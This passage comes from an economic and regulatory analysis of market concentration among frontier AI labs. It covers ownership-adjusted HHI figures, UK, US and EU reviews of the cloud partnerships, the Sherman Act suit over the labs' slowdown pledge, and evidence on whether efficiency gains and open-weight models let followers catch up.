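That gives about 3,220, the same as for a market of 3.1 equal firms. But this wrongly assumes that Google receives all of Anthropic's profits and makes its decisions. Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. Under the structure set out in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust elects most of the board.

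The economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, developed a modified HHI for such cases. If Google takes $100 of profit from Anthropic, its 13.4% stake loses $13.40 in value, so it gains only $86.60. For a stake β that brings no influence over the rival, the index rises by β times the product of the two shares:

0.134 × 25.8 × 19.4 ≈ 67

The modified index is about 2,290. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points in a market where the index is above 1,800. A full merger of the two labs would far exceed the 100-point threshold, while Google's stake alone would not reach it.

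The figure of 3,220 is an upper bound only if Google does not control Anthropic. If Google could set Anthropic's prices while owning 13.4% of it, O'Brien and Salop's formula would give about 6,000. This is higher than the figure for a full merger because Google would gain every customer that Anthropic lost to it but bear only 13.4% of Anthropic's losses.

The modified index comes from a model in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and it ignores Google's other income from Anthropic. Google earns more in rent and sales fees when Anthropic grows, so it has less incentive to take Anthropic's customers than its stake alone suggests. The index also omits Amazon's 14.6% stake because Amazon is not one of the five labs. Amazon holds notes that could raise its stake to 23.6%, but it can convert them only while it owns 12% or less.

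### The UK's three decisions

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) first examined the market as a whole in *AI Foundation Models: Initial Report* (2023), which proposed principles for keeping the market open, including access to inputs, choice for customers and fair dealing. In an April 2024 update, the CMA was more worried. It had found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It feared that large firms would restrict access to inputs such as computing, steer customers towards their own models, and use partnerships to strengthen their existing power. It also accepted that partnerships could help competition.

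The CMA can intervene in a partnership under merger law only if there is a "relevant merger situation". One company must gain control over another or move up to a higher level of control. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut lessons from the CMA's Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry* sets out three levels of control, which are material influence, de facto control and legal control. In 2024, the target also had to have UK turnover above £70 million, or the deal had to increase the companies' combined share of supply to at least 25%.

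None of the three partnerships met these conditions, but for different reasons:

- **Amazon/Anthropic (September 2024).** The deal was too small. Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million, and the two companies' combined share of supply was below 25%.
- **Google/Anthropic (November 2024).** The CMA concluded that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.
- **Microsoft/OpenAI (March 2025).** The CMA concluded that Microsoft had had material influence since 2019. It had not moved up to de facto control, so the CMA found no change that it could review.

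In its Microsoft decision, the CMA found that Microsoft influences OpenAI. It did not decide whether the partnership harmed customers, and it said its conclusion "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise", as quoted in Verdict's *CMA closes investigation into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*.

Some critics suspected that government pressure on regulators to support growth had influenced the CMA's decision to clear the partnership, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. The CMA announced the decision one day after formally opening the inquiry, but it had first requested comments in December 2023, according to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2025), so the one-day interval is weak evidence of haste.

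The reason for the Amazon decision probably no longer applies. The UK raised its turnover threshold to £100 million in 2025, but Anthropic would have passed that level in the third quarter of 2026 alone if just 1% of its revenue that quarter came from the UK. The CMA would still need to find that Amazon had gained influence through non-voting shares, supply contracts or both. In July 2025, a CMA inquiry into the cloud market found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of UK spending on cloud services, and the inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider special rules for both.

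### The US study and the European inquiries

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships, under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its staff reviewed the companies' answers and internal documents and published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* in January 2025.

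The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained shares in revenue, rights to be consulted, and in some cases exclusivity, and that the labs had to spend much of the investment on their partners' clouds. The staff were concerned that the deals could make computing and skilled engineers harder for other developers to obtain, make it costly for a lab to change suppliers, and give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that their competitors lack. They described these as risks to watch and did not try to measure whether competition had suffered.

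Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that its cloud partners have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", which confirms some of the staff's account. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it began the study, said in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about. The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI again, but this inquiry concerns safety and consumer protection rather than the partnerships, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

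The European Commission considered whether Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was a merger and decided in 2024 that it was not, because Microsoft had not acquired control on a lasting basis. EU merger law requires "decisive influence", a higher standard than the UK's "material influence". US law is broader than either and can prohibit the purchase of even a minority stake if it may substantially reduce competition. A partnership can therefore fall outside merger review in the EU and the UK but still be open to challenge in the US.

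The European Commission's policy brief *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* (2024) listed data, chips, cloud computing and skilled staff as possible barriers to entry. It warned that partnerships could entrench large firms and said the Commission would examine them under ordinary antitrust rules where merger rules did not apply. In November 2025 the Commission opened three inquiries into cloud computing under the Digital Markets Act, which places special duties on large "gatekeeper" platforms. Two concern whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers, and the Commission aimed to finish them within about 12 months. The third examines whether the law's duties suit cloud computing. Gatekeeper duties could make it easier for labs to switch suppliers, but they would not undo the cloud companies' investments in those labs.

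### Whether the partnerships helped competition

Defenders of the partnerships argue that there would be fewer frontier labs without them. Training was too expensive for start-ups to fund alone, and cloud companies had money and chips. Microsoft's backing helped OpenAI challenge Google, and Amazon and Google funded Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and with their own models. History supports this argument, since OpenAI and Anthropic are now among the leaders, and their failure would not have lowered concentration by any index.

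Critics reply that the labs could have raised the money elsewhere, without giving potential competitors fees, information and part of their profits. This was probably less true in 2019 or 2023 than it is now. Before the share offering, Amazon and Google had supplied Anthropic with about $41 billion, under a third of the $141 billion that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says it has raised. Anthropic now has other sources of money but still depends on the cloud companies for chips. The case for the original investments is therefore stronger than the case for the long spending commitments and sales fees that have since accompanied them.

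### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

On 12 September 2026, the four largest labs endorsed a slower pace of AI development, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the labs would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would not wait for one.

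Four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. They argue that the companies agreed to slow development, which could leave paying subscribers with worse products (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They based their complaint on the companies' public statements (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026).

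Whether the labs broke the law depends largely on whether they had an agreement. Firms in an oligopoly may lawfully copy each other if each decides for itself, so a lab that slows down because it expects its rivals to do the same has not necessarily broken the law. Amodei's remark about a waiver could help either side, because it suggests that the labs wanted to coordinate but did not think they were yet free to do so.

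If labs did make an agreement, safety may not excuse it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition was unsafe and left any exception to Congress. Labs can still cooperate on narrower matters, such as testing standards, with less legal risk. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether existing law can separate genuine safety work from a cartel or whether agencies need to give clearer guidance. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose rules for safety talks instead.

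A US waiver would not protect the labs everywhere. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that Europe has no equivalent body to ask for one. Under EU law, companies normally have to judge for themselves whether an agreement brings enough benefit to be legal.

It is also unclear whether a slowdown agreement would hold. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that the labs could form a cartel like OPEC, partly because Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, does not want to join one. The four companies in the lawsuit had about 84% of the five labs' computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Meta had the rest. Four companies could monitor one another fairly easily, but the longer they held back, the more Meta and the Chinese labs would gain by continuing to train larger models.

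## Whether efficiency gains broaden the field

High training costs keep newcomers out only while a good model stays expensive to train, and the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly. Better chips perform more operations per dollar. Better algorithms and training data reduce the number of operations a given capability takes, which is a gain in algorithmic efficiency. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that classified photographs with 93% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark, and by 2021 it cost $5, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The case that such gains will break up an oligopoly runs as follows:

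1. Every year, a given capability costs less to train.
2. More developers can therefore afford to reach it.
3. Those developers compete with the leaders.

There is strong evidence that the cost of reaching a given capability is falling, but it doesn't follow that newcomers can compete with the leaders. By the time newcomers reach last year's frontier, the leaders have usually advanced further.

### The access effect and the performance effect

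Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of better efficiency. The access effect reduces the money needed to reach a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect increases the performance that a given amount of money buys, which helps all developers, including the leaders. A technique that lets a start-up match GPT-4 for $10 million also lets a lab with $1 billion train a much better model than GPT-4. The large spender reaches each new capability first, and the others reach it later.

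The lead shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has improved them little since. The lead grows if the leaders raise their spending faster than everyone else or keep their discoveries secret. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues add that in direct contests, such as trading or litigation, a slightly better model can win most of the reward.

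### How long catching up takes

A simple formula gives the time a follower needs to match the leader's present model:

years = ln(compute gap) / ln(yearly efficiency gain × yearly growth of the follower's compute)

Suppose training efficiency triples every year and the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute. If the follower's compute stays constant, it needs ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years to match the leader's current capability. If its compute also doubles every year, it needs ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years.

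By the time the follower catches up with the leader's model, that model is 1.3 years old. If the leader's compute has meanwhile grown fivefold a year, in line with the trend since 2020, the leader has 32 times the follower's compute instead of ten times, and the follower has fallen further behind the current frontier.

Nobody knows the yearly efficiency gain at all precisely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of roughly three to four times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 16 or 60 times from the same data, depending on how it averages. The choice matters a great deal:

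| Efficiency gain per year | Time to close a tenfold gap with constant compute |
|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years |
| 10× | 1 year |
| 16× | 10 months |
| 60× | 7 months |

### Why measured lags are shorter

Open-weight models are the best measure of how far followers trail, since many of them come from developers with much less compute than the leading American labs. On a general index of capability, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models three months behind the best closed models in October 2025. The lag averaged four months between January and May 2026.

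The lag between open-weight and frontier models is longer in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months previously.

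All of these are well below the 1.3 years in the example, although a tenfold gap in compute is realistic. Anthropic spent about 11 times as much as Z.ai on research and training compute in 2025. To close a tenfold gap in six and a half months, a follower would need combined gains in efficiency and compute of about 70-fold a year.

This may be partly because catching up is easier than leading. A follower knows that a capability is possible and often has some idea of how the leader achieved it, so it can skip many failed experiments. MIRI's higher estimates measure this kind of progress.

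A follower can also train on a leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT model with 3% of the training compute. A reduction that large would more than offset a tenfold gap in compute. But distillation requires a better model to learn from, so it helps a developer follow much more than it helps it lead. Leaders can also restrict access or go to court. In an industry letter published by Microsoft (2026), signatories including Amazon and AMD accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, but ask for targeted rules rather than sweeping restrictions on the techniques. It is unclear how much distillation has contributed to today's open-weight models.

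The measured lags may also be too short. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a four-month lag would be nearly eight months. Private tests may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosts that may degrade them. Comparisons of released models also miss any better ones that the labs keep to themselves.

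Finally, a lag in months does not measure the capability gap between two models. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. A follower six months behind has a larger gap to close after a jump like that than during a period of slow progress.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, in January 2025. RedMonk (2026), an analyst firm, dates the start of the real race between open and closed models to Christmas 2024. In its technical report, DeepSeek calculated a cost of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Many people took this as the price of matching OpenAI, and on 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

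The figure covers the cost of renting chips for V3's final training run. It excludes salaries and, as the technical report states, earlier research and experiments. The extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost another $294,000, according to figures DeepSeek published in September 2025. The total is low for a training run, but it doesn't include the cost of building a lab that could do it.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost 63 times as much to train as DeepSeek-V3 and used 115 times as much compute. The compute ratio looks too high, because Du puts GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, about six times Epoch AI's estimate. On Epoch's estimate, GPT-4.5 used about 19 times as much compute as V3.

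GPT-4 is a better comparison, because V3 clearly matched it. Training V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-4's compute, and V3 came out 21 months later, which implies an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year. The true gain was larger, since V3 was the better model, but it can be explained without a break from the earlier trend. The surprise was more that the company following the trend was Chinese and gave its model away.

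DeepSeek affected prices. It charged $0.55 per million input tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $15 for its reasoning model o1. Eleven days after R1's release, OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini at $1.10. Du infers that o1's price had reflected market power rather than cost. This is plausible, but DeepSeek may have accepted little or no profit to win users.

By late 2026 DeepSeek was one of several Chinese developers close behind the leaders. In AISI's tests, its V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched older closed models, and Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the four best models on a widely used index on 1 September were closed and the next four were open. The best open model was three points behind the leader at 60% of the price. People who concluded in early 2025 that more developers could get near the frontier were therefore largely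 right. But the frontier itself had not become cheap, as some believed at the time, since the leading labs have multiplied their compute spending since then.

Open weights also let a company sell a capable model without training one. This adds competitors in serving models but not in developing them, and the added competition lasts only as long as a few developers keep publishing their weights. RedMonk notes that the best American models are now all closed, partly because scarcity is profitable.

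### Diminishing returns to compute

The leaders' advantage might fade even if they keep outspending everyone. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that it will, because each further increase in compute improves a model less. They start from a standard scaling law for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

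C is effective training compute, and loss cannot fall below 1.7 however much compute is used. Two developers start with $1,000 each. For both, chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold. One keeps its budget constant, while the other increases it about 3.6-fold a year. The difference in loss between them peaks at 0.20 after 3.3 years, then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years, even though the larger developer is by then spending over 300,000 times as much.

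The formula is sound, but loss probably does not capture what customers pay for. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in ability, and that models trained on their own generated data may not follow the same law. Their evidence is also mixed. The gap to the best model has narrowed among models sold at similar low prices, but it looks constant or growing among models of similar size, a comparison that comes closer to holding training compute constant.

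*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026), by three members of the same group and two colleagues, narrows the claim. It proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored out of 100. On a measure without one, the gap closes only if performance grows extremely slowly with compute (C), more slowly than log log C.

One software engineer might check an AI agent's work every few hours and want it to be accurate. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the cheap model eventually becomes as good as the expensive one for this engineer. Another engineer might want to hand over the longest possible task. Task length has no upper limit, so the expensive model stays ahead.

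The evaluation group METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time. Mozilla estimates from METR's data that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, which means closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If the best closed model manages 12 hours, the best open one manages about seven, and once both have doubled, the gap grows from five hours to ten. Open models have recently been improving faster on this measure, doubling every 3.9 months against 5.5 for closed ones, and at those rates they would catch up in about 11 months. Epoch's general index shows no such convergence so far.

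### Gains that need scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) contradicts the catch-up formula's assumption that a better algorithm helps small and large developers equally. Earlier research had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed modern techniques from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. The techniques they tested explained less than a tenfold gain.

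Most of the remaining gain they could explain came from replacing an older type of neural network, the LSTM, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with more compute more than it has helped smaller ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the apparent gains would therefore have been far smaller without growing compute.

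This hurts a university or a small start-up much more than DeepSeek, whose training runs are already large enough to get most of the Transformer's advantage. The conclusions also extend up to 10^23 FLOP, though the experiments used at most 10^18. The experiments leave out most of the gains from better data, which Epoch AI thinks explain much of recent progress and which smaller developers can also benefit from.

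### Distributed training

Developers can now spread a training run over several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two forms. In distributed training, one company coordinates several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many volunteers or firms contribute chips over the internet with no central coordinator. Both rely on methods that reduce communication between chips, often by a factor of 500.

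Decentralised training removes the need for one huge site with its own power supply, so a developer could combine several smaller clusters. It does not reduce the compute a model takes, and the largest companies can use it too. By 2025, decentralised projects had trained models of about 10 billion parameters, which performed worse than other models of their size. The start-ups behind these projects had raised about $145 million in total, which would cover less than a day and a half of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026.

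### Shares of usage and revenue

Customers on OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many different models, are spreading their business over more AI developers, as would be expected if efficiency gains were breaking up the oligopoly. Akimitsu calculates an HHI of 1,149 for usage on 20 July 2026, equivalent to almost nine equal firms and well below the 1,800 mark. The largest provider had 19% of usage, and Chinese open-weight models had about 66%. On a similar service run by the software company Vercel, open-weight models processed 56% of tokens in August, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

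Services like OpenRouter attract customers who like to switch between models. OpenRouter's figures exclude people who subscribe to ChatGPT or buy Claude through a cloud company. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) chose not to use its data in *Economies of Open Intelligence* because its users are a limited group and the figures are skewed towards models that are hard to get elsewhere.

Token counts also overstate the market position of cheap models. If open-weight models cost a fifth as much per token as closed ones, a 56% share of tokens would bring them only about 20% of the revenue.

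Du's index covers the wider market for running language models. It fell by 54%, from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. Du calls the result "moderately concentrated", but that label relies on the old threshold of 2,500 for high concentration, and 2,086 is above the current threshold of 1,800. The fall is probably real, although Du had no sales volumes and estimated market shares from proxies. For instance, Du gives DeepSeek 13%, which can hardly be a share of revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn only a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

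*Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (Thomas, 2026) explains why these figures conflict. Companies deploy models in so many ways that no measure, whether turnover, tokens, downloads or web traffic, covers the whole market, and nobody can convert one measure into another. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers pays the developer nothing and may appear only as a single download. Thomas therefore recommends examining competition directly, for example by surveying customers, instead of waiting for reliable market share figures. Lambert, who maintains a dashboard of such data, calls the available measurements "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026). Even so, a tenfold gap in revenue is too large to be explained by measurement error alone.

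### Cheap entry and interchangeable models

Cheaper training affects how many firms can build a model. Whether customers would accept that model in place of a leader's is a separate matter. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, combines the two into four scenarios:

| | Low capital barriers | High capital barriers |
|---|---|---|
| **Interchangeable models** | Generic AI: many firms sell cheap, similar models | Brent Crude AI: a few rich firms sell similar models |
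| **Distinct models** | Specialized Frontiers: different firms lead in different fields | Big AI: a few firms stay ahead and can earn oligopoly profits |

The market for routine work already resembles Generic AI. Many developers can train a model that is good enough, and customers on OpenRouter and Vercel readily choose the cheaper one. The top of the market looks more like Big AI. OpenAI and Anthropic earn far more than their Chinese rivals even though good substitutes cost less, so many customers must see a difference worth paying for. That difference may be capability, but some companies avoid Chinese models for security reasons, and others buy whatever their cloud company already sells.

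In the Brent Crude AI scenario, the leading labs would have few competitors, but price competition between similar models would leave them little of the profit that investors expect from an oligopoly. Gahntz argues that only the Big AI scenario justifies the labs' current valuations, and that the suppliers of chips and computing capacity do well in all four scenarios.
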